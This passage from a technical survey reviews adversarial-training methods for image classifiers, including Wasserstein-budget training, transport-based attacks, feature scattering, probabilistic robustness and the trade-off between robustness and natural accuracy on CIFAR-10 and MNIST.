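| PGD-AT with AWP | 85.57% | 53.91% | 49.91% |
| UDR version | 85.51% | 54.40% | 54.44% |

The AutoAttack gains are 0.86, 0.63 and 0.49 points. Each row appears to come from a single network. Gowal and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.23 points between repeated runs. With that much variation, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.33 points. All three gains are positive, and together they probably reflect a small but real improvement. For TRADES, the gain in robust accuracy is also smaller than the 0.77-point loss in natural accuracy, and changing β can also trade natural accuracy for robust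 accuracy.

The C&W (Carlini and Wagner) results are more striking. This attack has no radius. It minimises the squared ℓ2 length of the change plus a constant c times a measure of how far the classifier still is from making an error. Because it penalises distance at a fixed rate, it is the test in the paper that comes closest to a shared budget. Bui and colleagues ran it with c at 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. Averaged over the three settings, the UDR versions gained 5.3 points over PGD-AT, 1.9 over TRADES and 4.9 over AWP. W-PGD did not yet exist in 2022, so none of these networks faced an attack designed for a W₂ budget.

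On a ResNet-18, the UDR version raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD-AT from 42.5% to 44.8%, a larger gain over a much weaker baseline.

### Did the images share the budget?

Bui and colleagues attribute the gains to the flexibility of the soft ball. In an experiment on two-dimensional points, they placed three clusters in a row, containing 10%, 50% and 40% of the points. The first cluster formed one class, and the second and third formed the other. Starting from the same partly trained classifier, the soft-ball search moved points near the boundary further than PGD did and left distant points close to where they started, as a shared budget should. After full training, the UDR classifier had 82.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 74.5% for PGD-AT.

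But that test used a radius of 2, and PGD-AT had trained at a radius of 1. A method that lets some points move further than 1 during training has an advantage that need not come from sharing a budget. The penalty on movement also fell to zero during this experiment, whatever its starting value. Bui and colleagues explain that the average movement generally stayed below the budget. In that case the points were not competing for it, and small moves by some points did not enable longer moves by others.

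The images in the CIFAR-10 experiment did not share much of the budget either. At the end of training, 77.9% of the pixel changes were larger than the nominal radius ε, but none was larger than 1.1ε, or about 0.0345. The largest pixel change in each image averaged 0.034, which is so close to the maximum that most images must have changed by nearly the same amount. That average is also above the budget of 0.031, so the large changes did not depend on other images changing less.

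The shape of the cost explains why. Bui and colleagues recommend setting τ to twice the attack's step size, which is 4/255 on CIFAR-10. A move of 8/255 then costs 8/255, or 0.031, but a move of 9/255 costs

$$\frac{8}{255}+\frac{1/255}{4/255}\approx 0.281$$

That is nine times the average budget, so moving one image one extra step on the pixel scale would require leaving eight others unchanged. This leaves very little room for sharing the budget across images. At τ = 1 the extra penalty disappears and each perturbation uses an amount of budget equal to its distance, which gives the attacker a true W₁ budget. With that setting, natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 68.7%.

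All this makes the soft ball look like an ordinary ball with a slightly larger radius. Bui and colleagues tested that explanation by training PGD-AT at larger radii. These are the accuracies of ResNet-18 networks under 200-step PGD at four test radii:

| Training | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, radius 0.031 | 46.0% | 23.7% | 9.5% | 3.6% |
| PGD-AT, radius 0.034 | 46.7% | 24.7% | 10.1% | 3.7% |
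| PGD-AT, radius 0.037 | 44.9% | 23.7% | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| UDR version, nominal radius 0.031 | 48.9% | 26.3% | 13.0% | 7.1% |

A radius of 0.034, the soft ball's effective radius, produced only 0.7 of the 2.9 points gained at 8/255. PGD-AT also fell short with a fixed radius of 16/255 and with a radius that rose or fell between 8/255 and 16/255 during training.

A looser radius therefore explains about a quarter of the gain on this network, and budget sharing probably explains little or none of it. The rest may come from the search method. PGD clips each pixel's perturbation at a fixed limit, while the soft-ball search pulls each one back in proportion to its size, so the two can end at different points even if they cover almost the same region. Bui and colleagues suggest that their search reaches a better local maximum. They did not test this by running a soft-ball search with λ held constant,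 which would show whether adapting λ matters.

A simpler explanation for the large gains on MNIST is that the UDR version of TRADES probably trained on much larger changes than ordinary TRADES did. Both trained at a nominal radius of 0.3, but at a test radius of 0.4, the UDR version had 94.5% accuracy under PGD and ordinary TRADES had 0.6%. On MNIST, Bui and colleagues compute the pull-back from the ℓ∞ distance, whose gradient involves only the pixel that has changed most. Each search step therefore pulls back only that pixel. With 40 steps of 0.01 from a random start, many other pixels could move well beyond 0.3. Under AutoAttack at radius 0.3, the two networks were only 1.3 points apart.

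### Fine-tuning against a W₂ attack

Bai and colleagues avoid the price altogether. They keep the TRADES objective but let a W₂ attacker choose the perturbed images:

$$\min_\theta\Big\{\mathbb E\big[L(f(x),y)\big]+\beta\max_{W_2\text{ budget }\varepsilon}\mathbb E\big[L(f(x),f(x'))\big]\Big\}$$

The attack step uses W-PGD with ReDLR, a loss that stops the attack from using more budget on an image once the classifier gets it wrong. The training step uses cross-entropy instead, because ReDLR is flat on misclassified images and so gives the network no gradient to learn from.

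A W₂ budget covers the whole training set, but a training step sees only one batch of 512 images. To divide the budget, Bai and colleagues use Υ, the root mean square size of the loss gradients, which determines how far W-PGD moves each image. Before each step they estimate Υ from a random 10% of the training images. A batch B with gradient size Υ_B then gets the budget

$$\varepsilon_B = \varepsilon\,\frac{\Upsilon_B}{\Upsilon}$$

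If ε is 8/255, a batch whose gradients are 1.5 times the usual size gets a budget of 12/255, and one whose gradients are half the usual size gets 4/255. If the network stayed fixed, the attacks on each batch would together form a valid attack on the whole data set, since the average of Υ_B² over all batches is Υ². Unlike the soft ball, this method moves budget from one image to another, both within a batch and between batches.

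Bai and colleagues fine-tuned five robust networks for at most 20 passes each over 40,000 of the original CIFAR-10 training images. Before fine-tuning, they either added a little noise to all the weights or reset the last layer and trained only that layer. They used the remaining 10,000 training images to choose the best pass. The table below shows accuracy before and after fine-tuning, with both budgets at 8/255.

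| Network | Natural | Pointwise, 20-step PGD | W₂, 20-step W-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES (2019) | 84.92% → 83.71% | 57.05% → 59.99% | 42.99% → 50.53% |
| Chen and Lee (2024) | 86.54% → 85.44% | 60.14% → 62.12% | 43.76% → 53.42% |
| Gowal and colleagues (2020) | 89.48% → 85.93% | 66.44% → 63.39% | 50.99% → 52.14% |
| Cui and colleagues (2023) | 92.16% → 88.88% | 70.92% → 68.71% | 53.16% → 58.02% |
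| Wang and colleagues (2023) | 92.44% → 91.45% | 70.62% → 69.19% | 52.14% → 55.93% |

W₂ accuracy rose for all five networks. The first two, which had trained only on CIFAR-10, gained 7.5 and 9.7 points, and their pointwise accuracy also rose. The other three, which had trained on extra images, lost 1.4 to 3.1 points of pointwise accuracy. Bai and colleagues attribute this loss to fine-tuning on the small original data set after training on a much larger one. Every network lost some natural accuracy.

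The W₂ gains are large, but they were measured with W-PGD, the same attack used in training. On other networks, accuracy was 10 to 22 points lower under the two-stage attack by Le and colleagues than under W-PGD. A network could learn to resist W-PGD in particular, as networks trained on FGSM learned to resist FGSM, and only testing with a different W₂ attack could rule this out. Each figure after fine-tuning is also the best of eight configurations, which slightly inflates the results.

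The gain in pointwise accuracy is harder to interpret, because Bai and colleagues did not fine-tune the same networks with ordinary TRADES. Pang and colleagues changed only the weight decay and improved TRADES by about as much as the 2019 network gained here. Twenty more training passes with noise and a new learning rate might have improved accuracy no matter which attacker chose the images.

Another useful comparison would be fine-tuning with ordinary TRADES at a larger pointwise radius, such as 12/255 or 16/255. A W₂ attacker with a budget of 8/255 moves some images much further than 8/255, and a larger radius would also expose the network to larger perturbations. If this produced the same W₂ accuracy, sharing the budget during training would be unnecessary. Bai and colleagues also propose an objective that combines a pointwise penalty with a W₂ penalty, which might protect the networks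 that lost pointwise accuracy, but they left it for later because it needs too much computation.

### Letting images use each other's adversarial examples

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues return to a fixed penalty weight λ on squared ℓ2 distance and try to improve the search. They use small values of λ, so the objective has many local maxima and gradient ascent from each image may stop at a poor one. Fixing λ gives each image a separate problem. Their idea is that the search for one image can still help the search for another, because the problems differ only in the image from which distance is measured.

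Their own two-dimensional example has two points with a price of λ = 3, and it works as follows. The loss has a low hill on the right and a high hill on the left. Gradient ascent takes the point P = (−1, 1) to R = (2.17, 1.98) on the low hill, and Q = (1, −1) to S = (−3.96, −2.00) on the high one. The loss is about 159 at R and 469 at S. Subtracting three times the squared distance gives the attacker's objective for each choice of destinations:

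| Choice of destinations | Objective for P | Objective for Q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate searches: P to R, Q to S | 126 | 392 | 518 |
| Swapped: P to S, Q to R | 415 | 128 | 543 |
| Both to S | 415 | 392 | 807 |

The swap keeps the same two losses but reduces the total squared distance from 36.6 to 28.0, so the separate searches moved the samples farther than necessary. A set of moves is *cyclically monotone* if no reassignment of the destinations reduces the total squared distance. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that an optimal attack always has this property, and that separate gradient searches can violate it once the data have two or more dimensions.

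Sending both points to S helps the attacker far more than the swap does. Most of the gain in this example comes from sending P to a higher hill, and little comes from shorter routes.

Their first method, multi-start particle ascent, uses both effects. It runs gradient ascent on all the images in a batch, then lets each image switch to whichever point in the batch gives it the highest objective, and repeats. With enough samples in the batch, the points will cover all the hills in the objective, and the attack provably comes arbitrarily close to the best possible attack, whatever the penalty on perturbations. The proof doesn't need Sinha and colleagues' condition that this penalty be high, but it doesn't show that a practical batch of photographs is large enough.

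The second method trains a neural network to perturb the images. A single map takes every image to its adversarial version, and the attacker adjusts the map's parameters instead of adjusting each image separately, as PGD does. A map is cyclically monotone exactly when it is the gradient of a convex function (or, at a corner, one of the function's possible slopes). The attacker therefore uses a network whose output is convex in its input, and moves each image to the gradient of that output. The output is guaranteed to be convex if the weights between hidden layers are positive and the activation functions are convex and never decrease.

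### The transport methods on CIFAR-10

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues started with a ResNet-18 trained on natural CIFAR-10 images and trained it for 50 more epochs with each kind of adversarial training. They measured AutoAttack accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Wasted transport is the amount by which the best reassignment would reduce the average squared distance.

| Training | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack, ℓ2, 0.5 | Wasted transport |
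|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.12% | 0.20% | n/a |
| PGD-AT | 90.05% | 50.26% | 0.0008 |
| Fixed price, separate searches | 90.08% | 48.86% | 0.0008 |
| Fixed price, sampling method (WFR) | 91.03% | 50.37% | 0.0056 |
| Learned map without convexity | 89.46% | 44.27% | 0.0033 |
| Multi-start particle ascent | 91.39% | 54.47% | 0.0005 |
| Learned convex map | 91.41% | 57.71% | 0.0000001 |

The convex map beats PGD-AT by 7.5 points of robust accuracy and 1.4 points of natural accuracy. It also beats the unconstrained map by 13.4 points. The two attacker networks have the same depth and width, so this is good evidence that the convexity constraint helps a learned attacker. Training with the convex map took about six times as long as PGD-AT.

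Wasted transport is a less convincing explanation for the other differences. The two methods with the least waste are the most robust, as the theory would suggest, but the sampling method has the most waste and the third-highest robust accuracy. The amounts are also tiny. With the transport penalty of λ = 30 used in these experiments, removing all the waste from the separate searches would raise the attacker's objective by only 30 × 0.0008, or 0.024 per image.

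Photographs are also much further apart than the points in the two-dimensional example. Two CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 distance of 1 look almost identical, because a typical pixel value differs by less than 5 on the 0-to-255 scale. If every pair of images in a batch is more than 1 apart and no image moves further than 0.5, no swap can shorten the total distance.

Switching to another image's adversarial version should be just as rare. At λ = 30, a move of length 1 is worthwhile only if it raises the cross-entropy by 30, which would mean lowering the correct class's probability to about one in ten trillion. So multi-start particle ascent probably behaves almost like separate searches on CIFAR-10. Its 5.6-point lead over them may come more from its step settings than from the reassignment, since it took 30 ascent steps per image with constant step sizes, while the separate searches took 20 with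 adaptive ones.

The baselines are also weak. Wang and Liu's ResNet-18, also trained with PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, had 66.36% accuracy under AutoAttack with ℓ2 perturbations, presumably at the same standard radius. That is 16 points above the PGD-AT baseline here and almost 9 above the convex map. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues say they were not trying to build a state-of-the-art training pipeline and that their methods could be combined with one. Until someone does so, it is unclear how much of the 7.5-point gain would remain with a stronger baseline. The researchers also did not test their networks with W-PGD or any other shared-budget attack.

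The tests on natural changes, for which a Wasserstein ball is easier to justify, gave mixed results. On CIFAR-10-C, which adds blur, noise, weather effects and similar corruptions to the test images, multi-start particle ascent averaged 83.23% accuracy and the convex map 82.77%, ahead of ordinary training at 81.92% and PGD-AT at 79.89%. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set of test images, ordinary training did best at 87.12%, compared with 82.56% for the convex map and 80.28% for PGD-AT.

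## Does it help to train on many perturbations per image or to perturb a batch jointly?

Training on many perturbations per image helps a little. Adversarial distributional training, which learns a distribution of perturbations for each image, is about two points more accurate under attack than PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, or less than one point when the baseline is strong. Perturbing a batch jointly has done worse. The reported accuracy of feature scattering, one such method, fell from 60.6% to 36.64% under AutoAttack, below that of the original PGD-AT network. A newer approach targets random perturbations instead of worst-case ones and loses 13 points of accuracy under PGD.

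### A distribution of perturbations for each image

PGD-AT trains on a single point in each image's ball. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, replace that point with a probability distribution p over the ball:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{p}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big]+\kappa H(p)\Big\}\Big]$$

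H(p) is the entropy of p, which measures how spread out the distribution is, and κ is its weight. Without the entropy term, the attacker's best distribution would put all its probability on the worst point, because an average loss can't exceed the maximum loss. The method would then reduce to PGD-AT.

Suppose the ball had only two points, with losses of 2.0 and 1.9. With κ = 0, the attacker always picks the first. With the entropy term, the best distribution gives each point a probability proportional to e^(L/κ), so at κ = 0.1 the first gets 73% and the second 27%. A very large κ would make the two probabilities nearly equal, and training would then use little more than random noise. Dong and colleagues found that robustness generally rose with κ but fell when κ was too large. They used 0.01 in their main experiments.

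In the version that did best overall, the attacker draws a number for every pixel value from a Gaussian distribution and squashes it so that the change stays between −ε and ε. Seven gradient steps adjust the means and standard deviations. Each step averages over five random samples, so training takes about five times as long as PGD-AT. Faster versions train a second network to output a distribution for any image.

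The table shows robust accuracy at radius 8/255 (0.031 for TRADES). In the first three rows, an image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack in a set that includes FGSM, PGD and an attack on the network's internal features.

| Baseline | Test | Baseline alone | With learned distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, CIFAR-10 | Worst of the set | 48.26% | 50.56% |
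| PGD-AT, CIFAR-100 | Worst of the set | 24.49% | 27.13% |
| TRADES, β = 6, CIFAR-10 | Worst of the set | 52.64% | 54.21% |
| PGD-AT with early stopping, CIFAR-10 | PGD, 100 steps | 54.20% | 55.01% |

Natural accuracy hardly changed in the first and last comparisons and rose slightly in the other two. In the last row, where PGD-AT had early stopping and a better weight decay, learned distributions added only 0.8 points.

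The attacks did not include AutoAttack but seem to have been nearly as strong. They left the 2017 PGD-AT network with 44.89% accuracy, while Croce and Hein measured 44.04% with AutoAttack. The two figures for the feature-scattering network were 37.40% and 36.64%. The new method also stayed 1.9 points ahead of PGD-AT under the strongest setting of SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from queries. Both methods were more accurate under SPSA than under white-box attacks, which is some evidence against gradient masking. The new method would therefore probably keep most of its gain under AutoAttack.

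The learned distributions are about as strong an attack as PGD, so attack strength doesn't explain the gain. The PGD-AT network kept 49.97% accuracy against them and 50.03% against 20-step PGD. But the learned distributions give more varied examples. On an ordinary network, their samples were on average 1.95 apart in Euclidean distance, compared with 1.56 for PGD examples from different random starts. Dong and colleagues argue that training on more varied examples flattens the loss around each image. PGD-AT with five random starts per image would take about as much computation, and comparing the two methods would show whether learning the distribution matters.

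Despite its name, the method is still pointwise, because each image has its own distribution, confined to its own ball. Bui and colleagues' criticism of PGD-AT therefore applies here too. Dong and colleagues say that their method does not model changes in the data distribution.

### Making the perturbed images interact

Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018), in *Distributionally Adversarial Attack*, did link the images. Their derivation starts from a W₂ ball, but the algorithm clips every image to its own ℓ∞ ball, just as PGD does. Only the direction of each step is different. In a batch of M images, image i moves by a fixed amount in the direction of the sign of

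$$\nabla L(x_i)+\frac{c}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big[K(x_i,x_j)\,\nabla L(x_j)+\nabla_{x_j}K(x_i,x_j)\Big]$$

K is a similarity score, equal to 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. The first term is the ordinary PGD gradient. The sum adds the gradients of similar images, along with a force that pushes images apart. Setting c to zero gives PGD.

Zheng and colleagues tested the attack on PGD-trained networks, including one for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing:

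| Data set and radius | Runs per image | PGD | Distributionally adversarial attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 50 | 89.49% | 88.79% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.2 | 10 | 68.54% | 65.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1 | 45.09% | 44.98% |

With 10 restarts, it also produced the 44.71% that led the CIFAR-10 challenge in August 2018.

These gains come from better search. At a fixed radius, the joint problem splits into a separate problem for each image, so a perfect search around each image would find everything that a search with interacting images can find. Square Attack later supported this on MNIST, where it reduced the same network's accuracy to 88.25% by perturbing each image alone.

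The interaction is also weak. Zheng and colleagues set the width of K so that two images at the median distance have a similarity of 1/M. In a batch of 200, that is 0.005, which the formula then divides by 200 again. Other images can usually change the direction of an image's step only where that image's own gradient is close to zero. Such gradients are common in the MNIST network, whose first layer ignores pixel values below a threshold, which may be why the attack gained more there than on CIFAR-10. Zheng and colleagues' explanation is instead that CIFAR-10 is too complex and sparse for a sample of test images to represent its distribution. They report no training with the attack, so their results don't show whether interacting examples make better training data.

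### Scattering the features of a batch

*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (2019) brought joint perturbation into training. One motive was label leaking, in which an attack that uses the true label leaves traces of that label in the image, and the network learns to read them. Feature scattering makes its perturbations without labels:

1. Compute the class scores of the clean batch and of a perturbed copy.
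2. Find the cheapest way to match the perturbed images with the clean ones, where the cost of a pair depends on the angle between their class scores.
3. Holding that matching fixed, move each perturbed image within its own ball to make the total cost larger.
4. Train the network on the perturbed images.

The matching links the images, but it can also make the search miss a successful attack. For example, a batch might contain one ship and one truck, with class scores of (5, 0) and (0, 5). If the perturbations swap these scores, the classifier gets both images wrong. But the matching with the smallest total distance then pairs the perturbed ship with the clean truck and the perturbed truck with the clean ship, and that distance is zero. The search's objective therefore doesn't favor this attack, although the loss that PGD maximizes would be very high.

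On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the paper reported 68.6% accuracy under 100-step PGD, far above TRADES. Accuracy was only 60.6% when PGD instead maximised the margin between the highest-scoring wrong class and the correct one. The paper's NeurIPS reviewers found that gap suspicious, because the two losses usually give similar results after 100 steps. They also questioned the unusually heavy label smoothing, which makes a network's predictions less confident. Another warning sign was that a black-box attack did better than the white-box ones, but this turned out to be a reporting error, and two reviewers raised their scores. One still asked for stronger attacks that use no gradients.

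Croce and Hein then ran such tests on the network:

| Attack | Accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 64.42% |
| Square Attack, no gradients | 59.12% |
| APGD, score-ratio loss, untargeted | 48.96% |
| APGD, score-ratio loss, targeted | 37.29% |
| AutoAttack | 36.64% |

Changing the attack's loss lowered robust accuracy by 15 points, and targeting one wrong class at a time lowered it by almost 12 more. Square Attack also beat the gradient search on cross-entropy, which is a typical sign of gradient masking. The final robust accuracy is 7.4 points below that of the 2017 PGD-AT network, although natural accuracy is higher (89.98% against 87.14%). Dong and colleagues lowered robust accuracy almost as far, to 37.45%, with a single attack on the network's features.

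This rules out feature scattering as a stronger defence than PGD-AT, but not joint perturbation in general. The method also searched for perturbations without using the true label and softened the labels in training, and either change could have caused the masking. One reviewer had asked for a fuller comparison with a version that matches each perturbed image to its own original, which would remove the link between images and leave the rest of the method unchanged.

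### Training against random perturbations

A different goal is to make errors rare within the ball instead of absent from it. The probabilistic robustness of a classifier at an image x is

$$\mathrm{PR}(x)=\Pr_{\delta}\big[\text{the classifier is right about }x+\delta\big]$$

where δ is a random perturbation. This can be very different from robust accuracy. The linear ship-or-truck classifier fails a worst-case test on a truck with a score of −0.5, but its probabilistic robustness there is nearly 100%. That makes it a reasonable measure for sensor noise but a poor one for an attacker who can compute gradients.

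*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 networks and seven data sets. Some methods designed for probabilistic robustness lower the average loss over random perturbations, and others put more weight on the worst of them. In most cases, ordinary adversarial training beat these specialised methods on both probabilistic and worst-case robustness. The specialised methods had higher natural accuracy and a smaller gap between training and test results.

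A hybrid called AT-PR keeps an adversarial search but changes its target. As *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) formulates it, the search looks for the point in the ball with the largest all-error region around it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ k\quad\text{subject to every point within }k\text{ of }x+\delta\text{ being misclassified}$$

Correcting a wide region of errors should reduce the chance of a random error more than correcting a narrow region, even if the narrow region contains the highest loss.

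Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, start from a bound on the chance of error under random noise. A misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69, so the chance of error is at most the average loss under that noise divided by 0.69. Minimizing this bound directly would mean training on noisy images, which does little against worst-case attacks.

Their algorithm does something else. It uses noisy gradient steps to draw each perturbed image x′ from a distribution proportional to

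$$\exp\big(0.42\,L(\theta,x',y)-0.3\,\|x'-x\|_2^2\big)$$

This is a randomised version of the attacker with a fixed penalty, λ = 0.3/0.42 ≈ 0.71. In theory, reweighting the samples would recover the average over plain noise, but in a batch of different images it would put nearly all the weight on the easiest ones. The algorithm therefore uses a much weaker weighting, e^(−0.001L), where L is the image's loss. An image with a loss of 5 counts just 0.5% less than one with zero loss, so in practice this is close to ordinary adversarial training on randomly sampled attacks.

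The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last two columns give probabilistic robustness at two noise scales, estimated from 100 random perturbations per image.

| Training | Natural accuracy | PGD, 20 steps, 8/255 | PR, scale 0.1 | PR, scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.75% | 0.00% | 49.82% | 16.36% |
| PGD-AT | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
| TRADES | 79.62% | 48.78% | 94.33% | 77.33% |
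| AT-PR | 80.33% | 40.58% | 95.25% | 78.22% |
| Probabilistic adversarial training | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% |

Some of the probabilities are higher than natural accuracy, so they presumably cover only images that the network classifies correctly before perturbation. PGD-AT already provides most of the improvement over ordinary training, in line with *PRBench*. The new method adds 3.6 points at scale 0.2 but only 0.3 at scale 0.1, and it loses 13.3 points under PGD. The trade-off is better on CIFAR-100, where the same architecture gains 12.9 points over PGD-AT at scale 0.2 and loses 5.0 under PGD. On a wider CIFAR-10 network, the method beats the best baseline, MART, by just 0.3 points.

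Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir credit part of the gain to the weights. Removing them lowered probabilistic robustness at scale 0.2 from 80.62% to 79.81% on the ResNet-18, and from 67.12% to 63.98% on a wider CIFAR-100 network. Differences between training runs are a more likely cause of these drops, because the weights are so close to equal.

The test also favours a method that isn't limited to small perturbations. If 0.2 is the standard deviation of the noise, it corresponds to 51 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, while PGD-AT and TRADES trained on changes of at most 8. The comparison omits the obvious baseline of training on random noise as large as the test's. The only tests of worst-case accuracy were 20-step PGD and a 20-step C&W attack, which left 30.51%. AutoAttack could lower that further.

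## Why does robustness cost accuracy?

Adversarial training lowers natural accuracy partly because it stops a network from using weak features, which help on unaltered images but which an attacker can reverse. The stronger features that remain seem to take more data to learn. Nobody has proved that a trade-off is unavoidable for real photographs. The main evidence against one is that images of different classes lie far apart, but this doesn't rule out a trade-off.

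### What robustness costs in TRADES

The loss of accuracy is easy to measure with TRADES because β sets the weight on robustness. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a small network on MNIST at ten values of β. The table shows six of these values, with robust accuracy measured under 20-step PGD at radius 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 40-step PGD at radius 0.1 for MNIST.

| β | CIFAR-10 natural | CIFAR-10 robust | MNIST natural | MNIST robust |
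|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 99.35% | 93.21% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 99.29% | 95.45% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 99.24% | 95.57% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

On CIFAR-10, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of natural accuracy as β rises. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers natural accuracy by 4.3 points and increases robust accuracy by 18.2. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers natural accuracy by another 5.3 points and increases robust accuracy by only 6.0. The robust accuracy figures at low β may be too high, since TRADES is more prone to gradient masking there and these tests used only PGD. On MNIST, natural accuracy falls by just 0.25 points over the whole range, probably because the task is easier, as Zhang and colleagues suggest.

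### When no classifier can have both

Zhang and colleagues also constructed a simple problem in which the two goals conflict. Inputs are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the correct label flips every ε. If ε is 0.1, inputs from 0 to 0.1 are negative, inputs from 0.1 to 0.2 are positive, and so on. A classifier that follows this pattern exactly has no natural error. But every input lies within 0.1 of inputs with the opposite label, so an attacker can always fool it, and its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has 50% natural error, and attacks can't increase it.

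No classifier can have a robust error below 50% on this problem. Each negative input x has a matching positive input at x + 0.1. If the classifier labels x positive, it is wrong about x, and if it labels x negative, the attacker can cause an error by moving the positive input to x. As β grows from zero to infinity, the ideal TRADES solution goes from the classifier that follows the pattern to one that labels every input positive.

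The example works because inputs with different labels are close together. In general, if two such inputs are within 2ε of each other, their ε-balls share a point, and any label the classifier gives that point is wrong for at least one of them. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, this would require, for example, images of a ship and a truck that differ by at most 16/255 in every pixel value, which seems unlikely for real photographs.

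In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found a conflict that is harder to dismiss. Their inputs are like those in Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task, with one strong feature that matches the label with probability p, and d weak, noisy features with means of ±η.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of the weak features' sum gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker with radius 2η = 0.06 can make that sign give the wrong label just as often, but can barely change the strong feature.

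Tsipras and colleagues prove that, against this attacker, any classifier with a natural accuracy of at least 1 − δ satisfies

$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

Suppose p is 0.95 and the classifier's natural accuracy is 99%. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of natural inputs, but the classifier is wrong on only 1%. So when the strong and weak features disagree, the classifier can follow the strong feature at most a fifth of the time. The attack makes the two disagree on the 95% of inputs where the strong feature is right. The classifier gets at most a fifth of those right, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

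A classifier with 96% natural accuracy can have at most 76% accuracy under attack. One that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without an attack. More data can't remove this conflict, because the bound holds even for a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that, for linear classifiers, ordinary training produces a model that relies on the weak features, while adversarial training produces one that relies on the strong feature.

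### Do photographs have weak features like these?

The argument applies to real images only if they contain useful features weaker than ε and their stronger features sometimes indicate the wrong class, even for a classifier that uses them perfectly.

There is good evidence that ordinary classifiers use weak features. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, projected images onto directions that contain only a tiny share of the data's variance. Ordinary networks could still classify the projected images accurately, although small perturbations can overwhelm such directions. Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier on MNIST gives weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, whereas a robust one ignores pixels below some level of correlation.

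Adversarial training can remove such features selectively. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) trained toy networks to represent data with 70 deliberately non-robust features. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at every sparsity level tested, including two at which ordinary training dropped none.

However, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that manipulate brittle but predictive features from those that don't. Learning to resist the second kind need not reduce accuracy, at least not through the mechanism in the Tsipras model.

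It is much less clear that strong features must sometimes be wrong. People recognise photographs accurately and don't notice pixel changes of 8/255, so the strong features must carry most of the information. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because people ignore brittle features that networks use.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) makes a different objection, that the attacker in this model does not produce proper adversarial examples. With the numbers above, when the strong feature is right and the attacker reverses a typical set of weak features, the original label has only about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of being right for the altered input. An ideal observer would therefore say that the class had changed, but a person would still see the original class in a photograph altered by 8/255.

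Smaller conflicts between robustness and accuracy arise even with two Gaussian classes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* gives the best ordinary and robust classifiers under ℓ2 attacks when both classes have the same spherical spread. The two classifiers are identical if the classes are equally common and the attack radius is less than half the distance between the class means. If 80% of inputs belong to one class, the means are 4 standard deviations apart and the radius is 1 standard deviation, the robust classifier's natural accuracy is about half a percentage point lower than the ordinary one's.

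Robustness can reduce accuracy more when features have unequal spread. Suppose one feature has a mean of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, while another has a mean of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The small feature alone gives 98% accuracy and the large one 84%, but an attacker can erase the small feature's average signal by moving it only 0.1. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, for a simplified kind of transformer, adversarial training on Gaussian classes reduces natural accuracy even with infinite data, except in a special case.

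The conflict may also be confined to certain images. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses a linear model in which the useful features of some "hard" examples are weaker than ε. Adding more of these examples to the training set raises natural accuracy but lowers robust accuracy on other hard examples, and it lowers both on easy examples.

### When there are too few images

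Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, training may have too few examples to find it. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved this for two Gaussian classes with means θ and −θ. The entries of θ have a typical size of 1, and each of the d features has noise with a standard deviation of up to a constant times d^(1/4). One training example is enough for 99% natural accuracy. Robust accuracy at a fixed ℓ∞ radius ε can take about ε²√d examples, and no learning algorithm can achieve it with many fewer.

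Suppose d is 10,000, σ is 5, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and the classifier's weights are one training example multiplied by its label. Each weight is mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels over 10,000 features. For a new input of the positive class, the score has a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of about 2,600, so natural accuracy is above 99.9%.

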